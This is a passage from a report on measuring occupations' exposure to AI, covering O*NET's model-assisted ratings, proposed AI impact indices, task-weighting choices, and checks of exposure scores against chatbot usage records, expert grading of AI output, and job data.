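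Oswald said that when the models and specialists clearly disagreed, the models were almost always right. If so, the correlations understate the models' accuracy. But he could see which ratings came from the models, and he had helped set the standard. A new reviewer who didn't know the source of each rating would have provided better evidence.

The Center published the result in release 30.1. Its procedure for later updates is to rerun the prompt when an occupation's description or tasks change and have a specialist review the ratings that change most. If one of the three models becomes unavailable, the Center is to test a replacement on the original 125 occupations and recalibrate.

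### From work styles to AI exposure

The study is good evidence that language models can approximate specialists' ratings of a familiar construct. Psychologists have studied personality at work for decades, and the five specialists mostly agreed on which traits help in which occupations. The models still needed the specialists' ratings for the prompt examples and calibration.

There are no equally trusted ratings of AI exposure, partly because few people know both the job and the technology well. A team could copy the work-styles prompt to have models rate exposure, but it would have no comparable examples to include. It also couldn't tell whether the models' scores were consistently too high, as the raw work-style ratings were.

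The review would also be harder, because O\*NET has no survey data on exposure to compare with the new ratings, as it did for older work styles, which it had surveyed for years. The benchmark would go out of date much faster too. The personal qualities that a job requires change slowly, so the Center can use the specialists' ratings of the 125 occupations to test new models for some time, but it would have to replace exposure ratings regularly.

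Researchers can test claims about AI exposure more directly than claims about personality. The work-styles study compared the models' judgements with other people's judgements, but it did not test whether empathetic or cautious workers perform better in a given occupation. Mertens and colleagues tested AI more directly by having experienced workers grade what the models produced.

### Other machine-assisted content

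O\*NET has also used AI to write task statements. Release 29.3 added emerging tasks involving drones to 55 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The tasks came from a new source that combines AI with input from subject specialists, and the initial search used ChatGPT, according to the Center's report on the project. Such a search could find new work that workers don't add when they fill out the survey, but the drone tasks, like other emerging tasks, started without ratings.

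O\*NET had earlier used machine learning to rate occupations on vocational interests. These ratings cover six broad types of interest, such as artistic, social and investigative, and help people find work they might enjoy. In release 28.1 the Center published interest profiles for all 923 occupations. It produced them with supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, rather than with a prompt and a rubric. In release 30.2, from February 2026, the Center updated the profiles of 871 occupations with what it calls a machine learning-expert method. *Updates to Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes for the O\*NET Program* (Javalagi and Dahlke, 2026) describes that update, which drew on data from release 30.0.

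### Sixteen proposed AI indices

In June 2026 a HumRRO team (Putka and colleagues) that included two of the work-styles researchers proposed that O\*NET publish its own measures of AI's impact. They recommended 16 indices, all of which language models would help produce.

| Index | What the models would assess | Separate scores for automation and augmentation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Whether AI can show the level of each type of knowledge or skill that the occupation requires | No |
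| 3 and 4 | Whether a software skill, or a skill named in job vacancies, is related to AI | No |
| 5 and 6 | Each task statement | Yes |
| 7 and 8 | The whole occupation, from its description and tasks | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Each contextual behaviour, such as mentoring new staff | Yes |
| 11 and 12 | The whole occupation, from its description and contextual behaviours | Yes |
| 13 and 14 | The whole occupation, from its description, tasks and contextual behaviours | Yes |
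| 15 and 16 | Individual job vacancies | Yes |

The proposal defines augmentation as AI assisting people who remain fully responsible for decisions, and automation as AI acting without human approval. For example, AI drafting the payroll for a clerk to approve is augmentation, while AI calculating the pay and sending it to the bank by itself is automation. Indices 5 and 6 would score every task separately for each, so a task could score high on both. O\*NET OnLine could show these scores beside the task.

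The proposal differs from earlier exposure studies mainly by including contextual behaviours, such as helping colleagues, cooperating and putting in extra effort. Psychologists who study job performance count these as well as the tasks in a job description. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect these behaviours much less than tasks, so they think studies of tasks alone may have overstated how much of a job AI can do.

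That is plausible, but O\*NET has no lists of contextual behaviours. The team would have language models write a list for each occupation and then have models rate it. No worker would have confirmed that the behaviours are part of the job, the way surveyed workers do for task statements. If the lists were generic, the indices would differ little between occupations.

The vacancy indices would show how jobs with the same title differ between employers, which a single O\*NET profile can't do. But employers write vacancies partly to attract applicants, and the quality of the vacancies varies, so the team would use only those that meet a minimum standard for describing the job.

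The rating method would resemble the one for work styles. Several models would each run the same prompt several times, and the index would be the average of their ratings. Each prompt would define AI and the type of impact, describe the item to be rated and provide a scale. It might also refer the model to a summary of current AI applications, which another language model could write. Disagreement between models would give each score a margin of uncertainty.

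The team also suggests publishing changes over time, perhaps quarterly. If the Center switched models between releases, a rise in a score would be hard to interpret. The team recommends testing replacement models first, as was done for work styles, but that procedure relied on a fixed set of specialists' ratings.

### How the team would test the indices

One of the two kinds of check in the proposal is for reliability. The team would estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of model and how much from rerunning the same model. The work-styles study already did this, and its calculation would be easy to reuse.

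To check validity, the team would write down in advance how the indices should relate to each other and to outside measures. For example, two measures of AI's effect on task performance should correlate strongly, even if one is based on ratings of single tasks and the other on ratings of whole occupations. Measures of different things, such as tasks and contextual behaviours, should correlate less, even if they use the same method. Indices that differ in both what they measure and the method they use should correlate least.

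The work-styles ratings passed a similar test. The models' and specialists' ratings of the same work style had an average correlation of 0.84, while the models' ratings of two different work styles had an average correlation of only 0.40. The second figure would have been much higher if the models had rated every style from one overall impression of the occupation.

Automation and augmentation may be harder to tell apart, since their scores in *Digitised workflows* were nearly interchangeable. If each task's two scores turned out nearly the same, the Center would have little reason to publish both. Putka and colleagues accept that fewer than 16 indices may remain after testing.

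The outside measures would be exposure indices from earlier studies and, in some cases, independent expert ratings. Both could contain the same mistakes as the models' ratings, especially since language models produced several of the earlier indices. The outline doesn't include testing AI systems on a sample of the tasks, which would show whether a high automation score was correct.

### What O\*NET has decided

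The 16 indices are still only a proposal. The report leaves the decision to adopt any of them to the O\*NET Program, and HumRRO's own summary also calls them recommendations. O\*NET's log of updates up to October 2026 lists no decision, pilot or data on AI's impact.

The Center seems more willing to use AI for ratings it already publishes. In its September 2026 report on expanding the work context questions, it describes the new definitions as a foundation for future AI-assisted methods of collecting and maintaining information. The 2025 work-styles study also named work context and abilities as areas where models might replace surveys or analysts. Most work context ratings now come from workers, who can report whether they work remotely or spend the day at a screen. A model would have to infer this from the occupation's description, so the Center would first need to test the model's ratings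 against workers' answers.

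## What is lost between a task list and a score for an occupation?

Employment and wage data come by occupation, so most studies combine their task scores into one score per occupation. They nearly always use a weighted average:

occupation score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

When an occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores, researchers have to choose the weights because O*NET doesn't record how workers divide their hours. The average also leaves out differences between workers, links between tasks, and any work missing from the task list.

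### What the weights assume

Suppose an occupation has three tasks, which take up 10%, 30% and 60% of the working week.

| Task | Score | Equal weight | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 1 | 1/3 | 10% |
| Preparing the payroll | 0.5 | 1/3 | 30% |
| Serving customers at a counter | 0 | 1/3 | 60% |
| Occupation score | | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both results are correct, but 0.50 measures exposure across the list of tasks, while 0.25 measures exposure across the working week. Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, weight tasks equally and so interpret the result as the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed. This is different from the share of working time spent on those tasks.

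Equal weights also make the score depend on how finely O*NET divides the work. If O*NET listed drafting letters and proofreading them as separate tasks, each scored 1, the equal-weight average would rise to 2.5 / 4, or 0.625, even though the work was the same. The time-weighted score would stay at 0.25.

Weighting tasks by their importance ratings is the most common alternative to weighting them equally, but it changes occupation scores little. Steele and Cruz recalculated the 2018 machine-learning scores of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock with and without importance weights, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.986 across occupations. They chose equal weights, which let them cover 923 occupations instead of the 659 that had importance ratings. In *Digitised workflows*, the corresponding correlation was 0.979.

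Scores weighted by importance correlate highly with unweighted scores because importance ratings vary so little. Among the 28 tasks of bookkeeping clerks, the highest rating is 4.76 and the lowest is 3.56, so the most important task gets only a third more weight than the least important one. The time clerks spend on each task could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Because importance weights are nearly equal, the high correlations don't show that weighting is unimportant.

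Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. *Digitised workflows* counted the occupations that ranked in the upper half on its own measure but not on the older index by Felten and colleagues. Equal weights and importance weights both gave a count of 45. The count ranged from 36 to 57 across all six composite scores that the researchers tried, some of which combined the ratings in quite different ways, and 33 occupations were included under all six.

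### Estimating how long tasks take

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, tried to recover time shares from O*NET's relevance and frequency ratings. Their final sample has 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. They gave each frequency category a number of times per year, such as 1 for "yearly or less," 24 for "more than monthly," 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more." They then calculated

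times per year = relevance × sum of (share of respondents in each category × times per year for that category)

and divided each task's result by the total for all tasks in the occupation.

A few respondents can have a large effect on a task's weight, as the shuttle-driver task in the O*NET data dictionary shows. All the drivers considered the task relevant, 83% did it daily and 7% did it hourly or more. The daily group contributes 0.83 × 260 = 216 times a year, the hourly group 0.07 × 2,080 = 146, and everyone else fewer than 11, for a total of about 370. The 7% who answered "hourly or more" therefore account for about 40% of the total. O*NET's frequency percentages are also its least precise task ratings.

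By this measure, an occupation's three biggest tasks take up about 31% of its labour input on average, and the top five take up 46%. In an occupation with 19 tasks, the median in the data, any three tasks would take up 16% if all tasks had equal weight.

Bouquet and Sheffi then applied their shares to the US workforce, using the labels that GPT-4 gave each task in 2023. They measured labour input in full-time-equivalent workers and split each occupation's wages among its tasks in proportion to the time spent on each. The first column below is a plain count of tasks from the comparison by Mouchel and colleagues.

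| GPT-4's label | Share of tasks | Share of employment | Share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Exposed to a chatbot alone | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Exposed through added software | 41% | 42% | 52% |

Tasks that AI could speed up through added software account for about 52% of wages but 42% of employment, because they are concentrated in better-paid occupations. The wage figures assign the same hourly wage to all work within an occupation, so they can't be used to tell whether the exposed hours are more valuable than the rest.

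The first two columns are almost identical. Weighting by time and employment hardly changed the economy-wide totals, but weighting by pay changed them a lot. Individual occupations may still have moved up or down, with the changes cancelling out in the total.

The method is weak because it treats every occurrence of a task as equally long. A clerk might take a one-minute call every hour and spend a full day closing the accounts twice a month. The method counts 2,080 calls and 24 closings a year, so it assigns calls 99% of the time spent on the two tasks. The calls actually take about 35 hours a year and the closings 192, so the true share for calls is 15%.

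Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by recalculating the shares with longer durations for all non-routine tasks. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long as routine tasks, and 56% when they took five times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. In the example above, durations differ by a factor of 480, and the test gave every non-routine task the same multiplier, so it probably understates the error for single tasks.

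Giving too little weight to long, rare tasks could make an occupation's score too high or too low. The score will be too high if the rare task is a negotiation that AI can't shorten, and too low if it is an annual report that AI can draft.

The other check used wages. With tasks weighted by frequency, workers earned about 6% more for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated their occupation was in a few tasks, after controlling for education, industry and how routine the work is. This relationship vanished or turned negative with weights based on importance, relevance or core status. The weighting schemes therefore measure different things, but the result is only indirect evidence that frequency measures time, since wages depend on many other factors.

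According to Mouchel and colleagues, Anthropic's usage index instead has Claude estimate how long each task takes. This accounts for differences in duration, but both the weights and the scores then depend on a language model's judgement. Bouquet and Sheffi recommend calibrating durations against time-use surveys, in which people record what they did during the day.

### Workers with the same job title

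O*NET publishes averages and percentages for each occupation but no individual records. A researcher can learn that 60% of clerks prepare the payroll and 60% handle tax forms, but not whether they are the same clerks. An occupation's score therefore describes an average worker, whose mix of tasks may not match that of any real worker.

Suppose six of ten clerks do work that scores 0.8 for exposure, and the other four do work that scores 0.2. The average is 0.56, so a study that counts workers in occupations above 0.5 will count all ten. If only four clerks scored 0.8 and six scored 0.2, the average would be 0.44 and the study would count nobody, although four clerks are highly exposed. Averages thus overstate the number of exposed workers in some occupations and understate it in others.

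Research on earlier kinds of automation found that the overstatement was larger. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, whose estimates of the share of jobs at high risk in OECD countries fell to between 9% and 14% when they allowed for differences in tasks within occupations. Those figures concern older technology, and the direction of the error could differ for language models.

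The remedy with the most data behind it is to take tasks from job advertisements. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies. Eight language models estimated how much of each task current AI could perform. About 65% of the variance in these scores was between tasks in the same role, while a role's profession and grade together explained only 4%.

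The remaining 31% was between roles with the same profession and grade. An index that gave one score to each combination of profession and grade would therefore not capture nearly nine-tenths of the variation between roles (31 of 35 points). The share would presumably be lower for O*NET, which has over 900 occupations, compared with 31 professions in the Civil Service. Some of the variation may also come from how managers write adverts rather than from the work.

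In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), job adverts for senior positions tended to be more exposed to AI than those for junior positions in the same occupation. A single score for the occupation would then be too low for senior staff and too high for junior staff.

Averaging task scores also loses information about how exposure is spread across tasks, even for a worker whose tasks match the list exactly. A role with ten tasks that each score 0.5 has the same average as one with five tasks at 1 and five at 0, but a worker in the second role has unexposed tasks to move on to when AI takes over the others. Hampole and colleagues therefore measured both the average exposure and how concentrated it is. Ledingham and colleagues did the same, and labelled roles with high, even exposure "Displacement" and those with high, uneven exposure "Augmentation."

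They then checked whether the two measures predicted recruitment. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure was associated with about 10% fewer vacancies. Uneven exposure was associated with slightly more vacancies, as the theory predicts, but this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The average has so far been the better predictor, though this evidence comes from one employer.

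Job adverts describe the jobs that employers are filling rather than the ones people hold, so Ledingham and colleagues reweighted their adverts to match the Civil Service workforce. Putka and colleagues found no study from the past seven years that assesses whether adverts describe jobs well. They suggest having a language model check a large sample of adverts for the features of a sound job description, which would identify incomplete adverts but not inaccurate ones.

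### Tasks that depend on one another

A weighted average of task scores is the same whatever order the tasks are done in. But order affects how much time AI saves, because a person usually has to check AI's output before using it.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in one go, the data scientist checks only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain.

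Suppose each of the five steps takes an hour by hand, checking AI's work takes half an hour, and AI makes no mistakes. If AI does steps 2, 3 and 4 as a chain, the job takes two hours by hand plus one check, or 2.5 hours. If AI can instead do only steps 1, 3 and 5, each needs its own check, and the job takes 3.5 hours. Three of five steps are exposed in both cases, so an average would score the two jobs the same. It would understate the savings when exposed tasks are adjacent and overstate them when they are scattered.

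Chaining can also lead a firm to give AI tasks that it does relatively badly. Even if the data scientist would build a better analysis by hand, doing so would break the chain and require a separate check of the data. The firm may prefer to leave the whole chain to AI, but only if AI is reliable enough, because a longer chain has more places to fail.

To test this, Demirer and colleagues needed the order of tasks, which O*NET doesn't record. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, and they used a published classification of business processes in which practitioners had listed the steps in order. They took exposure from the human labels in *GPTs are GPTs* and actual use from records of Claude conversations.

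Steps done by AI occurred in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those in which the exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. Neighbouring steps are often alike, so AI might do both even without any advantage from chaining. A comparison of similar steps in different workflows partly addressed this, and showed that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps next to it. The results fit the theory, but the evidence comes from one company's users, and a model supplied the order of steps for O*NET occupations.

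Dependence between tasks also affects what happens to workers. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of the others. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, which then matter more, and labour income can rise. They conclude that exposure averages will overstate displacement in such jobs, which is a criticism of how people use the averages rather than of the averages themselves.

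One remedy is to give each task the score of its least automatable detailed activity, as Gao and Huang do. A task with activities at 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.2, where an average would give 0.55. This cautious rule suits measures of full automation better than measures of assistance, because AI can save time on part of a task that it can't finish. The rule also changes few scores, since O*NET links the average task to only 1.3 activities. Gao and Huang then combine the task scores with an importance-weighted average, so one low-scoring task doesn't cap the score for the whole occupation.

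As another remedy, Putka and colleagues recommend having language models read the full task list and rate the occupation as a whole, because a job may not be the "sum of its parts." They would then compare this rating with the average of the task scores. A gap between the two could mean that the model accounted for how the tasks fit together, or equally that it relied on a general impression of the occupation. Nobody has yet produced these ratings to find out.

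### Work that the list leaves out

Workers also help colleagues, mentor new staff and smooth over disputes, but little of this appears in O*NET's task lists. If AI affects this behavior less than it affects the listed tasks, as Putka and colleagues expect, scores based only on those tasks are too high.

The size of the error depends on how much time unlisted work takes. If it takes 15% of a clerk's week and scores 0.1, and the listed tasks average 0.5, the corrected score is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.44, a modest change but enough to matter near a cut-off. With the same scores, a supervisor who spends half the week on unlisted work would fall to 0.30. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because people may use AI for unlisted work too. For example, new staff who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague are using AI for part of what mentors do.

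*GPTs are GPTs* warns, in a passage quoted by the review *AI Exposure Scores*, that its analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a breakdown into tasks doesn't represent how people do most of the work in an occupation. The review also notes that when Yin and colleagues rescored the tasks with newer models, the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. It connects this to the judgement and relationships that task statements omit. That is plausible, but models could also disagree about supervisors for other reasons, such as vaguely worded statements.

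O*NET's 41 generalized activities already include coaching and developing others, which workers rate for importance in every occupation. Researchers could use those ratings to estimate where unlisted work matters most, but they still wouldn't know what share of working time it takes. The model-written lists that Putka and colleagues propose would be more detailed, if they proved accurate.

### Tasks that are newer than the list

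A fixed list can't include work that appears after O*NET compiles it, including work that AI creates. Ledingham and colleagues had a language model redesign 10,000 Civil Service roles around AI. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance, mostly reviewing AI's output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. Managers didn't make these changes, but reviewing AI's output is the kind of task that an older list would leave out.

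If a job gains tasks that people have to do themselves, a score based on the old task list is too high for the changed job. If AI can do most of the new tasks as well, the score may be too low. Some occupations are also missing from O*NET. *AI Exposure Scores* notes that it has no separate category for data workers, whose labour supports the training of AI systems.

O*NET adds new task statements without ratings, so a study that weights tasks by frequency or importance must drop them or guess their weights. *Digitised workflows* gave its 845 unrated tasks, 4.5% of the total, equal weights within their occupations. Bouquet and Sheffi's method for time shares can't cover unrated tasks.

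Exposure scores calculated from job adverts respond faster than scores from a fixed task list, which stay the same until somebody recalculates them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* calculates exposure from adverts, and its scores for occupations changed gradually from quarter to quarter.

Employers may also move existing tasks from one job to another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that researchers who treat each job's tasks as fixed can get the sign of AI's effect on wages wrong. Suppose firms respond to AI by splitting a broad clerical job, and the clerks who remain specialise in difficult accounts and earn more. Researchers would attribute the raise to AI exposure, although it came from the change in the job. Gans finds that the error has no general direction, so researchers would have to measure how firms have changed the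 tasks in each job.

### Comparing one release with another

A single O*NET release contains task lists from different years, so a gap in exposure between two occupations may partly reflect when O*NET last surveyed them. A statement about filing paper forms could get a lower score than a newer one about filing the same forms online, which would make occupations with older lists look less exposed.

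The tasks themselves also change. *AI Exposure Scores* counts twelve quarterly updates since 2023 in which O*NET added, dropped or re-rated tasks, and an online tool from the same team tracks the changes. Scores from 2023 therefore no longer match the current list exactly. Mouchel and colleagues scored 18,796 tasks but could compare only 18,200 with the 2023 labels, so up to about 3% had no counterpart.

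Rewording task statements appears to have little effect on their scores. *Digitised workflows* scored 2,002 tasks as they appeared in three O*NET releases (28.2, 29.1 and 30.2), using the same model and prompt each time. Scores for how digital a task is correlated at 0.992 between the first two releases and at 0.955 between either of these and the third. Some of the remaining difference may be random variation in the model's answers.

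But the test included only tasks that were in all three releases, so it couldn't measure the effect of adding and dropping tasks, which probably changes an occupation's score more than new wording does. If O*NET replaced five of a clerk's 28 tasks, each scored 1, with five scored 0, and the other 23 scores stayed the same, the equal-weight average would fall by 5/28, or about 0.18.

Researchers can rescore the old task list to see whether AI has become more capable, or score the old and new lists with the same model and the same description of AI to see how the work has changed. Comparing an old score for the old list with a new score for the new list mixes these two changes with any difference between the scoring models.

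## Do the scores match what AI can do and where it is used?

Comparing raters with one another can't reveal a mistake they all share, so researchers also need evidence from outside the ratings. They have records of the tasks people bring to AI, grades for the work AI produces, and data on jobs. None of these measures exposure itself, so a score can disagree with them and still be right. Clerks may avoid AI for payroll because their employer forbids it. AI may write a good payroll memo without saving much time, and a firm that halves the time it spends on payroll may still keep all its clerks.

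### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. They had Claude arrange O*NET's task statements in a tree of broader and narrower groups, then work down the tree to find the task that best matched each conversation.

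A task counted as used if at least 15 Claude conversations from at least five accounts matched it, a threshold that protects users' privacy. By this count, 36% of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% in at least three-quarters. The physical therapist tasks that met this threshold included research and patient education but not hands-on treatment, as an exposure rubric would predict.

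Using data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 tasks in Claude conversations, about a sixth of O*NET's list. Across all the reports so far, the share of occupations where Claude was used for at least a quarter of tasks had risen to 49%. That share barely changed in the next report, published in March (Anthropic, 2026), because almost every task in the new sample had appeared before. People may have already found most of the tasks for which Claude is worth using. But the minimum count also leaves out rare work, since a task that only a few hundred specialists do would seldom produce 15 conversations in a sample of a million.

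A conversation can match an occupation's task even if nobody in that occupation was doing it. Handa and colleagues point out that a question matching a dietitian's task may come from a person planning their own meals. In the November data, 46% of conversations were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. By February 2026 the personal share had risen to 42%.

Matching each conversation to a single task is also a problem because O*NET lists similar duties under several occupations. A question about a spreadsheet of wages could match a bookkeeping clerk's task or a payroll clerk's, but it is counted for only one of them. Handa and colleagues got very similar results when they allowed several matches, which suggests that single matching has little effect on the overall pattern, though it could matter more for a single occupation.

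### Does use follow predicted exposure?

In a 2026 report for Anthropic, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared Claude use with the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. The middle column below shows the share of all O*NET tasks that GPT-4 gave each label, from the comparison by Mouchel and colleagues.

| Label | Share of O*NET tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 45% | 3% |
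| Exposed through added software or images | 41% | 29% |
| Exposed to a chatbot alone | 14% | 68% |

If the labels had nothing to do with use, about 45% of use would fall in the first row. Tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself also make up a far larger share of use than of the task list, which gives some support to the distinction on which raters agree least. But ten tasks accounted for 24% of conversations in November 2025, and correcting errors in software alone accounted for 6%. A few correct labels for coding and writing could therefore produce much of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that the labels are correct for the thousands of tasks that rarely appear.

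A task with a high score and no observed use is harder to interpret. *GPTs are GPTs* rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. They think the rating is right, and suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can delay adoption. Pharmacists may also be using another company's AI product. Heavy use is fairly good evidence that AI can do something useful with a task, but a lack of observed use is only weak evidence against a score.

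Massenkoff and McCrory also combined the two sources into a measure they call observed exposure. According to Steele and Cruz, a task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 matching conversations or if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it below 0.5. Otherwise

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

where the automated share is the part of the use in which people hand the task over instead of working on it with Claude. If 40% of payroll use were automated, payroll would score 0.7.

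By this measure, Claude covers 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while *GPTs are GPTs* implies that 94% is feasible. Some of the gap comes from the formula, since coverage would be only 47% even if people used Claude for every feasible task but always as an assistant. The measure also can't show that a predicted score was too low, because every task predicted to be infeasible scores zero.

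Massenkoff and McCrory checked the measure against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment forecasts for 2024 to 2034. Forecast growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, while the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* had no such relationship with the forecasts. This modestly supports using records of AI use, but it compares one prediction with another.

In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) also linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. It asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The shares they reported were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the predicted scores. People in occupations that scored higher on either measure tended to report larger shares.

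Regular Claude users are likely to know what it can do with their own work, which makes them better raters than most. But about 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The question was also stricter than the one in *GPTs are GPTs*, because AI can halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone. So one would expect answers below the predicted scores even if every score were correct.

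### Microsoft's measure and the classifier's errors

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, all at Microsoft, used 200,000 US conversations with the company's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. They matched the conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities instead of its tasks so they didn't have to choose between similar duties in different jobs.

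GPT-4o first wrote separate summaries of what the user wanted and what the AI did, in wording like O*NET's. These can differ, as when a person who wants to repair a printer is repairing equipment while the chatbot is explaining technical details. A program then ranked all 332 activities by how close in meaning they were to each summary, and GPT-4o went down the list 20 at a time to decide which matched.

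The score for an occupation is

score = sum of (weight × completion rate × scope share)

The weight is the activity's importance in the occupation. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the user's task, and the scope share is how often it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The sum includes only activities that make up at least 0.05% of use.

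Suppose a job has two activities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope share of 0.5. If the second activity accounts for 0.04% of use, it falls below the cut-off and adds nothing, so the job scores 0.24. At 0.05%, the activity counts and the job scores 0.40. The researchers found that changing the cut-off hardly affects the order of occupations but strongly affects the size of the scores, so they advise using the scores only for comparisons.

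The scores correlate at 0.73 with those in *GPTs are GPTs* across occupations, weighted by employment, so the two sets share about half their variance. That is a reasonable match between a prediction made in 2023 and a record of what people did in 2024. Part of the match may only reflect that both sets separate desk work from physical work, which is the objection Rai raised about exposure scores in general.

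Earlier studies found that exposure rises strongly with wages, but Microsoft's Copilot scores have a correlation with wages of only 0.13. Some individual scores also look odd. Legal support workers, who are mostly paralegals, score 0.06, the same as helpers in the construction trades. Mouchel and colleagues, who weighted scores from seven models to fit Claude use, gave paralegals 0.86. No group of occupations scores above 0.38 on Microsoft's scale, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in rank is real. Perhaps few people used a free chatbot for legal work in 2024, so the activities involved fell below the cut-off.

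The classifier is another source of error. On 195 conversations that people had also labelled, kappa was about 0.40 between GPT-4o and the people, and about 0.51 among the people themselves. Raw agreement was well over 90% only because almost all of the 332 activities are irrelevant to any one conversation. If two raters each choose three activities, a kappa of 0.40 means they have about 1.2 in common, and 0.51 means about 1.5. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right answer. Random errors largely cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but consistent confusion between two particular activities would not.

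Success is even harder to judge. When other researchers tested the completion classifier on a public set of chats, its kappa with human labels was 0.29 or 0.12, and the kappa between two human labelers was only 0.25. Anthropic's success rates have a similar weakness, because Claude judges its own success.

The results also depend on which users a study covers. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applied the same general approach to about 789,000 public chats and found less use for education, and more for protective services such as policing, than Anthropic had. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied the Copilot method to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, so its data should exclude most personal use.

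The way people use AI is also changing, and agents now carry out long jobs in many Claude sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. A rise in the number of tasks seen could therefore come from a change in the software.

### Experienced workers grade the output

Records of use cover only the tasks people chose to bring to AI, and people probably avoid tasks they expect it to fail. Mertens and colleagues avoided that selection by choosing the tasks themselves and having experienced workers grade AI's answers. Their full pool has 11,536 O*NET tasks, and they have tested about 58% of it so far. Graders needed at least six months' experience in the occupation, picked a task from a list for their job, and weren't told that AI had written the answers. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data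 they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems.

The share of answers that a manager could use without edits varied by field in a surprising way.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
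| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Ranking these fields by exposure score gives nearly the opposite order. On the scores that Frank and colleagues use, construction is the least exposed of the 22 major occupation groups, at 0.07, and computer work the most, at 0.74. But the two results are compatible. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks with a substantial written part, so for builders they graded things like estimates and safety reports, which AI does well but which are a small part of a builder's work. An exposure score mostly reflects how many of an occupation's tasks AI can help with, while the grades measure how good that help is on the tasks tested. Graders in different fields may also have different standards.

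The no-edits test is stricter than the usual definition of exposure, because a draft that needs editing can still save a lot of time. About 90% of answers were rated at least "useful with edits" (a score of 4 or higher). The researchers didn't ask whether using the answer would halve the time the task takes, so the grades can't show whether a particular task's exposure label is correct.

The study also cannot show which tasks were wrongly scored as unexposed, because nobody tested the 37% of tasks that GPT-4 screened out. Grading a few hundred of those tasks would show how often GPT-4 was wrong.

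The study is more informative about how fast scores go out of date. AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. Newer models raised the rate by 8 to 10 points a year on short and long tasks alike. Doubling a task's length lowers the rate by only about 2 points, so a year's progress makes up for four or five doublings. The researchers therefore estimate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, though they prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

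If progress is this even, old scores should be too low for nearly every task but still rank text-based tasks fairly well. This fits the earlier finding that raters agree more on the order of occupations than on how many workers are exposed.

Mertens and colleagues project that the best models will produce usable work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the success rates are for AI that is more than a year old.

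### Exposed jobs before and after ChatGPT

Data on jobs are the least direct check on the scores, because exposure doesn't determine what employers do. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a central task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. A study that finds job losses in exposed occupations supports both the claim that the scores are right and the claim that employers respond to AI by cutting jobs. If it finds no losses, either claim could be false.

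Timing is another problem, because many studies treat ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the moment AI arrived and compare exposed occupations before and after it. Frank and colleagues tested this assumption by using monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to calculate the risk that a worker in each major occupation group and state was claiming benefits.

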